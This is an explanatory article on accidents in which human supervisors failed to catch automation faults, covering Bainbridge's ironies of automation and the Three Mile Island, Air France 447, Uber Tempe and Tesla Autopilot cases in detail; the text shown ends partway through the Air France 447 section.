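# Accidents where human supervisors failed to catch automation faults

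## How people supervise automatic systems

In human supervision of automation, an automatic system does a job while a person watches it, ready to step in. Control room operators in power stations, airline pilots in cruise, and drivers whose cars can steer and brake for them all work this way. The person is there for cases the designers could not automate or did not foresee, and sometimes because the public would not accept a dangerous machine with nobody in charge.

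Sometimes an automatic system breaks down or reaches the limit of its design, and the person who is watching it, or should be, does not see the problem, does not understand it or acts too late. Official investigators have reconstructed several such accidents in detail. In 1979 operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania did not realise that cooling water was escaping from the reactor through an open valve. In 2009 the pilots of Air France flight 447 lost control of an Airbus over the Atlantic after the autopilot disconnected. In 2018 a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking down. From 2016 onwards several drivers of Tesla cars crashed while Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, was steering.

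### The five steps of supervision

A *supervisor*, in the sense used here, is the person responsible for watching an automatic system and stepping in when it fails, whether the job title is operator, pilot, test driver or simply driver. An *automation fault* is a breakdown, wrong output or design limit of the system, or of the equipment and instruments it works with, that calls for human action. Supervision catches a fault only if five things happen:

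1. A fault occurs.
2. The system shows it, by a light, a gauge or an alarm, or the world shows it, as when a person steps into the road ahead.
3. The supervisor looks.
4. The supervisor understands what the sign means and what it calls for.
5. The supervisor acts while acting can still work.

Airliner design relies on much the same sequence. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), from the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, explains that the safety model assumes that when something goes wrong, the crew will keep control of the aircraft, detect the anomaly, make some sense of it, reorder their tasks and take the right action within an expected time. A designer might write this down as a single step, "crew responds", but it is likely only under several conditions. The signs have to be credible, stand out enough to pull the pilots away from whatever they are doing,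 and lead quickly to the right procedure. The first actions also have to be close to reflexes, and nothing else in the cockpit may suggest doing something different.

The steps do not always happen in order. People's understanding of a situation affects both what they do and what they look at next. The operators at Three Mile Island believed that the valve had closed, so they disregarded other readings that pointed to a leak. Practice can also reduce the steps needed before acting. A pilot who has drilled the first response to an alarm can carry it out before working out the cause.

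### Modes, handovers and time

A *mode* is one of several states of a system in which the same input or display has a different effect or meaning. The caps lock key, for example, switches a keyboard between two modes. *Mode confusion* is acting on a wrong belief about which mode a system is in or what it will do in that mode. A driver who thinks the car is in reverse when it is in drive, for instance, presses the accelerator and hits the garage wall. The modes of the Airbus A330 on flight 447 differed more subtly. In the normal mode, the flight computers kept the aircraft from stalling (losing lift because the wing meets the air at too steep an angle) even if a pilot held the stick fully back. After certain failures, they switched to a mode called alternate law, in which the stick commanded climb and descent in much the same way but the computers no longer prevented a stall.

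A *handover* happens when control passes from the automatic system to the person, with or without an alert. Cruise control hands over when it cuts out and leaves the driver to hold the speed. How well a handover goes depends largely on two quantities. The *time budget* is the time between the first moment a person could perceive the problem and the last moment when acting would still work. For milk on a hot stove, it starts when the foam begins to rise and ends just before the milk spills, even if the cook is out of the kitchen. The *takeover time* is the time the person needs to look, understand, decide and act. The person can prevent an accident only if the takeover time fits within what is left of the time budget.

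*Automation complacency* means monitoring a system less closely because one has come to expect it to work. A writer who stops proofreading because the spell checker has always caught the mistakes is complacent, though not necessarily lazy. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, cites evidence of complacency from simulated industrial plants, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are less complacent when the task is simple and more complacent when the automation rarely fails, so making a system more reliable also makes them worse at detecting the failures that remain.

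### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic paper on this problem. It is about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. It begins with a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and wants to remove him. The designer automates whatever he knows how to automate and leaves the operator the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks. The operator is left to watch the machine do the routine work and to take over in abnormal conditions, which are rare and difficult.

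Operators who only monitor an automatic system gradually lose the manual skills they need to take over from it. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while a beginner swings back and forth around the target. After years of monitoring, an expert may control the process like a beginner and have trouble telling whether a swinging gauge is caused by a fault in the plant or by his own clumsy correction. Operators usually have to take over because something is already wrong, so the situation calls for more skill than average.

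Operators also need practice to maintain their knowledge of a process, because people recall best what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire. Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over at once has no time to do this and must decide on minimal information.

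"Ironies of Automation," Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper, argues that monitoring is close to hopeless for people, even though it looks like the easier of the operator's duties. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm is therefore needed to detect abnormal conditions, but someone still has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if engineers installed the computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them. Automation can also hide a fault, because a controller that keeps correcting for a drifting variable conceals the drift until it is too large to correct. The paper recommends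 that automatic systems should fail obviously.

For failures that unfold within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If none was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. For slower failures, she recommended regular hands-on control or simulator practice. The most successful automated systems may therefore need the greatest spending on training, because their operators seldom have to intervene.

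The argument rests mostly on reasoning from a modest number of studies, and it includes no figure for how often supervisors fail. In one experiment she cites, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but in a complex cockpit simulator performance was better with an autopilot. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects to the remedies, criticizing the habit of treating variation in human performance as a liability to be managed by training, procedures, design and more automation. On this view, few of those measures would work without people's ability to adapt. The two arguments are compatible, because a person can be a poor monitor of a quiet display and still be the only part of the system able to deal with something new.

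### Driver assistance and self-driving cars under test

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, according to how driving is divided between the car and the person. At Level 2 the car controls steering and speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and remains responsible for avoiding hazards. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system. From Level 3 upwards the system does all the driving within its *operational design domain*, the roads, speeds and conditions in which it is designed to work. Someone must still be able to take over when prompted at Level 3, but not at Level 4.

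Uber intended its test car to reach Level 4 and drive without a supervisor, but the system was unfinished and the company expected errors. For protection in an emergency, it relied mainly on an operator in the driver's seat. Uber instructed her to watch the road, hold her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and intervene when an emergency arose.

Supervising a Level 2 car is nearly the same job as supervising a prototype, because both require the driver to sit still, watch and be ready to take over. But Uber's operator was an employee with three weeks of training and a camera facing her, while a Tesla driver is a customer who may take a name like Autopilot literally. The NTSB thinks such brand names can add to public confusion about what the cars can do.

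### Four cases and their faults

The table compares the cases. Everyone on board flight 447 died, according to the Aviation Safety Network's accident database.

| Case and year | Automatic system | Supervisor | Deaths | Step that broke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Reactor relief valve and emergency cooling | Control-room operators | None in the accident itself | Showing: a light gave the command sent to the valve, not its position |
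| Air France 447, 2009 | Autopilot and flight computers of an Airbus A330 | Two co-pilots, then also the captain | 228 | Understanding |
| Tempe, 2018 | Uber's experimental driving system | One test driver | 1 | Looking |
| Tesla crashes, from 2016 | Autopilot (Level 2) | The car's driver | 1 at Williston, Florida (2016); none at Culver City, California (2018) | Looking |

The last column is a judgement, and the Air France entry is the most open to dispute. The pilots noticed the autopilot disconnection and called out the loss of the speed indications, but they did not connect that loss with the procedure written for it. However, no cockpit message clearly showed that the airspeed readings disagreed, so one could instead place the first break at the showing step.

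"Fault" means quite different things in these rows. At Three Mile Island, it was an ordinary mechanical failure in which a valve stuck open. An automatic safety system then correctly pumped water into the reactor. The operators thought there was already too much water and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. If they had left the pumps alone, the core would not have been damaged, despite the stuck valve.

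The Air France autopilot disconnected as designed. Its computers compare several airspeed readings and disconnect the autopilot when too few of them agree. The readings disagreed probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure speed. Uber's car reported no sensor or system failure on the fatal trip. Its sensors detected the pedestrian, but the designers had made no provision for people who cross away from a crosswalk. The NTSB included driver inattention and overreliance on automation in the probable cause of both Tesla crashes in the table. Drivers of Level 2 cars may need to intervene even when nothing in the car has broken, so they can't rely on getting a failure warning.

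### What accident reports can establish

Much of the detailed public evidence on these accidents comes from official investigations, which aim to prevent future accidents. The BEA does not apportion blame. The NTSB's "probable cause" is a formal finding on why an accident happened and does not assign legal liability. US law bars NTSB reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

Accident reports are most reliable about what machines recorded and when. The log from Uber's car gives its speed and its classification of the pedestrian at intervals of tenths of a second, and investigators checked the car's movements against data from separate modules built by Volvo, the car's manufacturer. Investigators can also use these records to correct a witness's account. The operator said that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no such activity, and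 records from her phone showed a video streaming throughout the trip.

Recordings can be delayed or incomplete, though. The Air France aircraft's flight recorders lay on the seabed for almost two years, so the BEA at first had to work from short maintenance messages sent by satellite. It interpreted one message as a sign that the crew had selected a different display mode, but the recorder later showed that they had not. The recovered data did not include the airspeed on the right-hand display, in front of the co-pilot who was flying. Investigators established that this airspeed was wrong for at most 61 seconds, but they could not determine exactly what he saw during that time.

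It is even harder to establish what people believed. The BEA says that pilot may have thought the aircraft was flying too fast when it was in fact stalling. It cites the noise of the air, the shaking, an arrow on the display that indicated acceleration, and his own remark that he had the impression of speed. But he also applied full thrust, which fits a response to a stall warning better than a fear of overspeed. The recordings show what he said and how he moved the controls, but these are consistent with more than one state of mind.

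Statements about what would have happened otherwise rest partly on measurement and partly on assumption. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the Tempe collision or make it less severe, based on measured speeds, lines of sight, braking tests and an assumption about where an attentive driver looks. Because an investigation starts from an accident, it cannot by itself show how often supervisors succeed. However, the BEA studied thirteen other flights for comparison that had lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise, and all of those aircraft stayed within their flight limits.

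## Three Mile Island: a light that showed the command and not the valve

The second reactor at Three Mile Island, TMI-2, was a pressurized-water reactor. In this common design, the water that cools the nuclear fuel is kept under high pressure so that it stays liquid far above its normal boiling point. Pumps circulate this water in a closed loop between the core, where it absorbs heat from the fuel, and the steam generators, where it heats a separate stream of water called feedwater. The feedwater boils, and its steam drives the turbine. If the feedwater stops, the turbine runs out of steam and the loop loses its main way of shedding heat.

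A tall tank called the pressurizer branched off the loop. It held water with a cushion of steam on top. Steam compresses much more easily than liquid water, so the cushion absorbed the change in volume when the water in the loop expanded or shrank. The pilot-operated relief valve at the top of the pressurizer was designed to open when the pressure got too high. Steam then flowed through a drain pipe to a tank on the floor of the containment building, the heavy structure around the reactor. Because a relief valve can stick open, the line also had a backup block valve that the operators could shut to stop the flow.

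High-pressure injection is part of the emergency cooling system. When the pressure in the loop drops sharply, two large pumps start automatically and force in about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. A reactor needs this water because radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying and producing heat after the reactor shuts down. At TMI-2, the decay at first produced about 6 percent as much heat as the nuclear reaction had, enough to destroy the core if the water around it disappeared.

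### From the first pump to the block valve

Early on 28 March 1979 the plant was running at 97 percent of full power. Fred Scheimann, the shift foreman, was overseeing work on a polisher, a machine that removes dissolved minerals from the feedwater. Resin had clogged one of its pipes, and his crew was breaking up the clog with air and water. Water probably leaked into the air lines that control the polishers' valves, as it had at least twice before, causing the valves to close and the feedwater pumps to stop. Two operators, Edward Frederick and Craig Faust, were in the control room. William Zewe, who supervised both of the site's reactors that night, was in a small glass-walled office behind them.

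| Time | What the plant did | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 4:00:36 a.m. | The first feedwater pump stops | |
| 2 seconds later | The turbine shuts down. Pressure in the loop climbs, and the relief valve opens at 2,255 pounds per square inch, 100 above normal | |
| 8 seconds | Control rods drop into the core and stop the nuclear reaction | |
| 13 seconds | Pressure is back to 2,205 pounds, at which the relief valve should close. It stays open | Operators start a pump to add water, because the water in the loop shrinks as it cools |
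| 14 seconds | Emergency feedwater pumps are running, but closed valves block both lines | An operator notes the pumps and misses the lights for the valves |
| 48 seconds | Pressure is still falling, but the water level in the pressurizer starts to rise | |
| 1 minute 45 seconds | The steam generators boil dry | |
| 2 minutes | High-pressure injection starts | |
| About 4½ minutes | | Frederick stops one injection pump and cuts the flow of the other to under 100 gallons a minute |
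| 5½ minutes | Water in the loop begins to boil | Operators begin draining water from the loop |
| 8 minutes | | Faust opens the closed feedwater valves |
| 4:11 | An alarm signals high water in the sump of the containment building | |
| 4:15 | A safety disc on the drain tank bursts | |
| 5:14 to 5:41 | The four pumps that circulate the coolant have been shaking violently | Operators turn them off, two at a time |
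| About 6:00 | Radiation alarms point to ruptured fuel rods | |
| 6:15 | The water is below the top of the core | |
| 6:22 | The leak stops | Operators close the block valve |

The relief valve was open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of coolant left the loop, over a third of its capacity. Closing the block valve early on would have left the utility, Metropolitan Edison, with little more than a nuisance.

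The lights for the blocked feedwater lines, by comparison, showed whether the valves were open or closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that showed the closed valves, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. But because the lights showed the valves' positions, Faust found the fault and fixed it at once when he checked the row eight minutes into the accident. The delay didn't significantly affect the outcome, though it gave the crew another problem to work out.

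### What the light was wired to

The relief valve opened when it received electric power and was supposed to close when the power went off. The light on the control panel was lit only when the valve had power, so when the power was off, it was dark whether the valve had closed or jammed open.

At 13 seconds the control system cut the power and the light went out. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, which would usually have been right. But the light showed only the command, so it would go out whether the valve closed or stuck open. A switch moved by the valve itself would have shown whether it had closed.

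TMI-2 got the light after the same relief valve stuck open about a year before the accident. Someone had evidently recognized that operators needed to know about this valve, but the light could not show them that it was stuck open. The light may even have made matters worse. Without it, operators would have had to check the drain pipe and the tank to find out whether the valve had closed, and on 28 March both correctly indicated that it had not.

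Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor, did not tell its customers that relief valves had stuck open nine times at other plants it had built. Its training also did not stress that a valve stuck open amounts to a leak in the cooling loop. Metropolitan Edison's quality checks did not cover the valve because nobody had classed it as "safety-related". President Carter set up the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), better known as the Kemeny Commission, two weeks after the accident. It found that Metropolitan Edison's emergency procedure for a stuck-open relief valve did not state that the reactor would keep losing coolant until someone shut the block valve.

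### Why the pressurizer filled while the reactor drained

TMI-2 had no instrument that measured how much water stood over the fuel, so the operators judged it by the level in the pressurizer. This works well as long as the loop is closed and everything outside the pressurizer is liquid. Adding water raises the level, and a leak from an ordinary pipe lowers both the level and the pressure.

When a leak is at the top of the pressurizer, the water level there can rise even as coolant escapes. In this accident, the level rose at first because the pumps were putting in more water than the valve was letting out. Then the steam generators boiled dry, and the level rose further as the water in the loop heated up again and expanded. High-pressure injection also raised it. At five and a half minutes, the pressure had fallen so far that the water began to boil inside the loop. Steam takes up far more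 room than the water it comes from, so the bubbles forced liquid out of the reactor and up into the pressurizer.

Opening a warm bottle of fizzy drink has a similar effect. The pressure drops, bubbles form throughout the liquid, and the drink rises up the neck and overflows, although nobody has added any. Someone who could see only the neck might think the bottle was too full.

The level gauge correctly showed a lot of water in the pressurizer, but that level no longer indicated how much water was in the reactor. This fits the definition of a mode given earlier, since the same reading meant one thing while the loop was sealed and liquid and nearly the opposite once it was leaking at the top and boiling. The panel had no indicator for the change. The operators could have used the pressure and temperature readings to work out whether the water was boiling, but as the Kemeny Commission noted,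 no instrument combined the two. The operators knew in general that the water could boil, but they had never been specifically trained in why that was dangerous.

They had, however, learned to fear a full pressurizer. If water fills the tank completely, which operators call "going solid", the steam cushion disappears and small changes in temperature cause large swings in pressure that might damage the system. So when Frederick saw the level rising fast, he cut the injection back. The rising level, he testified, "led me to believe that the high pressure injection was excessive". Believing they were protecting the plant, the crew also drained water through the let-down line, a pipe for removing coolant in normal operation.

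Two readings contradicted the operators' belief that the loop had too much water in it. The pressure was still falling, and the coolant temperature had stopped changing after the injection started. The operators should have concluded from these two readings together that coolant was escaping.

### The other signs of an open valve

The best evidence that the relief valve was open was the temperature of the drain pipe below it, which escaping steam would heat. One emergency procedure at the plant gave 200°F (93°C) as the sign of an open relief valve. Another instructed operators to close the block valve at 130°F (54°C). Zewe remembered a reading of around 230°F that morning, and the recorded data reached 285°F.

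He discounted it for two reasons. The pipe was always warm, because the relief valve or another valve nearby leaked slightly; he had seen about 198°F in the logs and remembered readings just over 200°F. He also expected the pipe to stay hot for a while, because the relief valve had certainly opened for a few seconds. Both reasons were sensible in the first minutes, but the second weakened with time, since a pipe with nothing flowing through it cools. But nobody had given the operators adequate information about what temperature to expect after the valve had opened, or how fast it should drop.

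The first reason goes back to the weeks before the accident, when the pipe was already well above 130°F. Under the plant's own rule, the operators should have closed the block valve long before the accident, and the leak could not then have happened in this way. Metropolitan Edison instead let the plant run with the reading out of limits, and people got used to a number that should have made them act. The whole plant had acquired this habit, so it is hard to blame one night shift alone for it.

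Pressure rose in the drain tank, but even a brief opening of the valve would have sent steam there, so some rise fitted the crew's belief that the valve had opened and closed again. The tank's safety disc burst a quarter of an hour later, which did not fit that belief. By then water was running over the floor and into the sump. Someone in the auxiliary building next door telephoned Frederick to say that an instrument there showed more than six feet of water in the sump. He checked the control room computer and got the same figure. He did not know where the water came from and did not want to pump possibly radioactive water out of the containment building, so he recommended turning off the sump pumps. This was prudent, but nobody traced the water back to the valve.

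Other signs took more knowledge to interpret. At 4:20 instruments counted more neutrons than normal because steam bubbles had pushed water away from the fuel. Temperature and pressure in the containment building were climbing, and the operators responded by turning on fans and cooling equipment. Shortly after 5:00 the coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam along with the water. The crew saw the shaking as a threat to the pumps and pipes, so they shut the pumps down, as they had been trained to do. That ended the forced circulation of steam and water, which had still been carrying some heat away from the core.

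Of all the signs, the operators came closest to acknowledging the falling pressure, though they never explained it. George Kunder, the superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45 expecting a routine shutdown. He testified that he had never seen the pressurizer level rise above its range while pressure was low. The operators had never seen this either, in the plant or in the simulator. The two readings contradicted each other, and the operators relied on the one they had been trained to put first.

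### More than a hundred alarms

Within minutes of the first alarm, more than 100 others had gone off. The control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Faust later testified, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel".

A shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit, so a lit alarm did not necessarily mean that something new had gone wrong. To spot a new problem, an operator had to remember which alarms were already on or notice which ones had changed, while dozens were changing at once. Investigators also found many instruments out of calibration and many maintenance tags hanging from the panel, including the one over the feedwater light.

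The printed list of alarms could in principle have helped the crew work out what had happened first, but the Kemeny Commission found that the printer ran more than an hour and a half behind events. It also jammed at one point, and some of the record was lost. Several gauges went off scale, and some important indicators were on the back of the control panel.

Burns and Roe, the firm that designed the plant, recognized the danger of too many alarms during the design stage but never solved the problem. After an incident in April 1978, an operator complained to his superiors about the control room, but the utility took no corrective action.

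Alarm overload explains the crew's mistakes in the first fifteen minutes better than those in the second hour. An operator could have checked the drain pipe's temperature without using the alarm panel, and Zewe did check it, but the crew misinterpreted the reading. The alarms probably mattered most because they took up the time and calm the crew needed to question a belief they had formed in the first minute.

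### Who closed the block valve

The testimony is more complicated than the usual story, in which somebody with fresh eyes saw what the crew had missed. Shortly after 6:00, Kunder joined a telephone conference with two utility managers and Leland Rogers, the Babcock & Wilcox representative at the site. Rogers recalled asking whether the block valve was shut. Kunder did not know and sent someone to find out, and the answer came back that it was shut. The operators closed the valve at 6:22.

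Frederick, however, testified that the suggestion came from a shift supervisor arriving to take over the next shift. On another occasion he testified that he and the others closed the valve because they could think of nothing else to try. The Kemeny Commission left the question open.

Whichever of them it was, neither Rogers nor the arriving supervisor had watched the light go out at 13 seconds or spent two hours fitting each new reading to the belief that the valve was closed. Rogers was also on the telephone, away from the alarms. He asked about a single valve that anyone could check, which would have been a good question even from someone with no theory about what was wrong.

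The operators' next actions make it doubtful that anyone had fully worked out the fault. Someone who realised that the reactor had been losing water for more than two hours would want to refill it at once, but the operators did not turn high-pressure injection back up for almost another hour. When they did, at about 7:20, they kept the full flow on for only 18 minutes. Meanwhile, the core kept overheating. The Kemeny Commission estimated that the metal casing had failed on about 90 percent of the fuel rods, although nearly all the radioactive iodine stayed inside the plant.

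### Operator error or bad training

Several investigations concluded that operator error was the fundamental cause, noting that there would have been no serious accident if the crew had left the injection on. The Kemeny Commission agreed about the injection but thought this explanation missed the fundamental causes. It listed deficient training, confusing procedures, warnings that never reached the operators, and a control room that might be adequate for normal running but failed in an emergency. Given these problems, it considered an accident of this kind "eventually inevitable". It still considered the operators' inappropriate actions the major factor that turned an incident into a serious accident.

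The Commission also blamed the way people thought about the plant's operators. An official of the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), testified that his colleagues had treated the operator as "a force for good", so they considered it cautious to leave him out of a safety analysis. Engineers had concentrated on the sudden break of a huge pipe, which they studied thoroughly. People can't respond fast enough to such a break, so the engineers automated the response. Smaller leaks develop slowly and leave more to the operators. They got much less study, although a major federal risk assessment in 1974 had shown that they were much more likely. Bainbridge described a very similar pattern a few years later.

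The NRC commissioned its own inquiry, led by the Washington lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, which reported in January 1980. It too found that the operators had made errors, and it traced them largely to things outside their control, including training, procedures and misleading instruments. It considered management a greater weakness in reactor safety than hardware.

Some people in the industry thought neither report went far enough. Mike Derivan, in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, argues that the crew did what their training required. He had been the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with the same make of reactor, when a relief valve stuck open there in 1977, and his crew also cut back the injection. According to Derivan, Babcock & Wilcox taught operators a rule for controlling injection during a small leak, and the rule was correct for leaks from water-filled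 parts of the loop. But the company did not understand leaks from the steam space at the top of the pressurizer, so it did not teach operators that the pressurizer's water level could rise while the reactor drained. It enforced the rule so strictly, he writes, that an operator who broke it would fail the certification exam.

His analogy is a driving school whose simulator rewards students for steering the wrong way in a skid on ice. The students practise this, see it work in the simulator, and pass the test. They then crash on the first icy road, and the investigators blame them.

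A memo from November 1977 supports Derivan's account. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote it about the Davis-Besse event after talking to the company's training department. According to Derivan, the engineer thought that the crew there had responded correctly given their training, and both the engineer and the department assumed that pressure and pressurizer level would move in the same direction during a leak. The memo is much better evidence than the recollections of operators who had to explain a ruined reactor, because it predates the accident and comes from the company that provided the training.

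Derivan also points out that about a dozen licensed operators at two plants, eighteen months apart, made the same choice and believed it correct. That number probably overstates the evidence, since people on one shift influence each other and he himself describes some of the agreement as compliance, so it is fairer to count two crews. Even so, when two separate crews make the same mistake, their common training is a likelier cause than personal failings. Rogers, the manufacturer's representative, may have shared the operators' belief. In a later lawsuit between the plant's owner and Babcock & Wilcox, a lawyer told the court that Rogers had agreed, after the core was already damaged, that pressurizer level was the right measure of the water in the system.

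He is less convincing on why the official reports did not adopt his conclusion. He suspects that the investigators understood the gap in the manufacturer's knowledge and chose to leave it out, partly because of the coming lawsuit and partly because they feared what else might be wrong at other plants. He offers no document for this and calls some of it speculation. The parties settled the lawsuit in 1983 without a ruling on who was liable. The Kemeny Commission did publish much of what he thinks it suppressed. It reported that an engineer at another utility had analysed the combination of rising level and falling pressure more than a year before the accident, and that Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had both received his analysis. It also described a memo in which a senior Babcock & Wilcox engineer urged clear new instructions on keeping the emergency cooling on, 13 months before the accident.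 So some people at the company had seen the danger by then, but the company did not warn the operators.

Frederick's decision to cut the injection led to the loss of the core, but it is also the easiest decision to defend. He was following a rule he had learned and relying on a gauge he had learned to trust. The procedures did not cover a rising level with falling pressure, or when he could override an injection that had started automatically. "Operator error" accurately describes what he did, but it leaves out most of the reasons he did it.

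The crew's training explains the next two hours less well. No one had trained them to disregard a drain pipe at 285°F, and a written rule called for closing the block valve at less than half that temperature. Derivan argues that once the injection was off, the plant was in a condition nobody had analysed, and the operators could only hope for the best. His argument is fair for the boiling and the neutron count but weaker for the drain pipe, because the operators could have followed the rule without understanding the accident. The utility bears much of the blame for letting that rule lapse, and the engineers and managers who came in before dawn did no better with the evidence for more than an hour. But the crew had the temperature reading and enough time to act on it. A different crew with the same training might have shut the block valve much sooner, as Derivan's did in 1977, though it would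 probably have cut the injection first.

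## Air France 447: the autopilot hands over in cruise

On flight 447, a continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, whereas the crew at Three Mile Island had more than two hours to find an open valve. By the time the warning began, the aircraft had climbed about 2,500 feet and was losing speed, although two of its three airspeed probes were working again.

The aircraft left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with three pilots, so that one could rest at a time. Just before 2:02 a.m. UTC, the captain went to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. The flying pilot, in the right seat, was 32 and had 807 hours on the type. The monitoring pilot, in the left seat, was 37, had 4,479 hours on the type, and had just returned from his break. The autopilot was on, so both men were supervising it. They were entering the intertropical convergence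 zone, a belt of storms near the equator, at night and in cloud.

### How ice crystals produce a false airspeed

A pitot probe is a small tube that points into the oncoming air. Air piles up inside it, and a sensor measures the resulting *total pressure*. Other sensors on the fuselage measure *static pressure*, the pressure of the surrounding air. The difference between the two grows with speed. For slow aircraft the relation is

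total pressure − static pressure = ½ρv²

where ρ is the density of the air and v is the speed. At airliner speeds the calculation must also allow for the compression of the air. The cockpit display gives the speed that would produce the same pressure difference at sea level, so a reading of 272 knots at 35,000 feet means that the aircraft is really moving through the air at about 461 knots.

The A330 has three pitot probes, each with a heater and drain holes. They normally supply the left-hand display, the right-hand display and the standby instrument, respectively. Ice crystals bounce off the outside of a probe, so no ice builds up there, but some enter the tube. If they arrive faster than the heater can melt them and the holes can drain the water, they partly block the tube. The measured total pressure then falls towards the static pressure, and the computed speed falls with it. The BEA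 found no malfunction in the heating system and said that such blockages generally clear within a minute or two.

A false speed reading also makes other readings wrong. On this version of the A330, the static pressure sensors read slightly high in cruise, and the computers apply a correction that depends on speed. When the speed reading falls sharply, they apply the wrong correction, and the displayed altitude drops although the aircraft has not descended. In the BEA's worked example, a blocked probe makes the speed reading fall from 272 knots to 97 and the altitude reading from 35,000 feet to about 34,700, while a 30-knot headwind is displayed as a 249-knot tailwind. On flight 447, the altitude on the flying pilot's display fell by about 330 feet for this reason, just after he took the controls.

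### From normal to alternate law

Two sets of computers compare the three airspeeds. One set, the guidance computers, runs the autopilot, the autothrust (automatic control of engine power) and the flight director (a pair of bars on each pilot's display that show which way to steer). These computers discard any source that differs too much from the other two. If they discard two sources, they can no longer run any of these functions.

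The flight control computers convert stick movements into control surface movements, and they normally use the median of the three speeds. One blocked probe has little effect on the median, but two can lower it. The computers switch to alternate law if the last two usable speeds disagree too much, or if the speed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in one second.

Airbus had designed monitoring in the flight control computers to detect when several probes were blocked, and on flight 447 it worked almost at once. But the cockpit messages listed the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change to alternate law. None identified unreliable airspeed as the cause, so the pilots had to diagnose a fault that the computers had already detected.

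In this version of alternate law, the pilots lost the automatic limits on pitch, bank, speed and angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. They kept the limit on load factor, which prevents manoeuvres from overstressing the aircraft. A stall warning replaced the protection against stalling.

The stick also behaved differently in roll. In normal law, moving it sideways commanded a roll rate, but now it moved the control surfaces on the wings directly, so the pilot had to correct any roll himself. In pitch, the stick still commanded a load factor, so the aircraft would roughly hold its path if he left the stick alone. With one hand, he had to make active corrections sideways and almost none fore and aft.

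A conventional aircraft also gives the pilot a cue as it slows, because he has to pull back more to keep the nose up. In alternate law the A330 required no extra pull, so the flying pilot could not feel the loss of speed through the stick.

### The first 46 seconds

The table follows the BEA's reconstruction.

| Time (UTC) | Aircraft and displays | Pilots |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects with an alarm, and alternate law begins. The aircraft rolls 8 degrees to the right in two seconds | The flying pilot announces "I have the controls" and moves the stick left and back |
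| 2:10:07 to 2:10:10 | Airspeed readings fall, on the left display from about 275 knots to 60. The autothrust disconnects and the flight director bars disappear | The flying pilot makes large, rapid movements to level the wings and keeps raising the nose |
| 2:10:10 to 2:10:13 | The stall warning sounds twice, for less than a second each time | The monitoring pilot asks "What is that?" |
| 2:10:16 | The nose is rising towards 11 degrees | The monitoring pilot says "we've lost the speeds", then mentions alternate law. The flying pilot also remarks on the speed display |
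| 2:10:18 to 2:10:25 | The climb rate reaches 6,000 feet a minute | The monitoring pilot reads out messages in a disorganised way and turns on the wing anti-icing. The flying pilot moves the thrust back towards the climb setting |
| From 2:10:27 | The aircraft is still climbing | The monitoring pilot notices the climb and tells his colleague several times to descend. The flying pilot lowers the nose, but not enough |
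| 2:10:36 | The left display shows the correct speed again, 223 knots, at about 37,000 feet | |
| 2:10:47 to 2:10:50 | The nose is down to about 6 degrees, and the roll is under control | The flying pilot reduces thrust. The monitoring pilot starts calling the captain |
| 2:10:51 | The continuous stall warning begins at about 37,500 feet | The flying pilot selects full thrust and raises the nose again |

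The airspeed on the left display was wrong for 29 seconds, and on the standby instrument for 54. On the right display it was wrong for up to 61 seconds, an error the monitoring pilot accidentally prolonged. Shortly before calling the captain, he switched that display to the source that used the standby probe, probably to give his colleague a good reading. The standby probe was still blocked, while the probe the display had been using had cleared by 2:10:46 at the latest.

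The instruments also gave good evidence of the climb. An altitude alert, which sounds when an aircraft leaves its selected level, was on for 34 of the 46 seconds, and neither pilot cancelled it. It correctly indicated the most urgent problem, but it filled the cockpit with noise while they were trying to understand the failure.

The flight director was less helpful. The pilots had not switched it off, so its bars returned whenever at least two speed sources agreed. Before the autopilot disconnected, the bars had guided them to hold 35,000 feet. When the bars came back at 2:10:26, the mode had changed to holding a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, and from 2:10:42 the target was 1,400 feet a minute. Following the bars now meant continuing to climb, but only a small line of text on the display showed the mode, and neither pilot read it out. Nobody can establish how closely the flying pilot followed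 the bars, but the change could easily have caused mode confusion.

### How little the aircraft needed

The BEA used a computer model to separate the effects of turbulence from those of the pilot's inputs. A sideways gust started the first roll, but the pilot's own corrections caused the later rolls and almost all of the climb. If he had not touched the stick, the aircraft would have rolled gradually, with only small changes in pitch and altitude.

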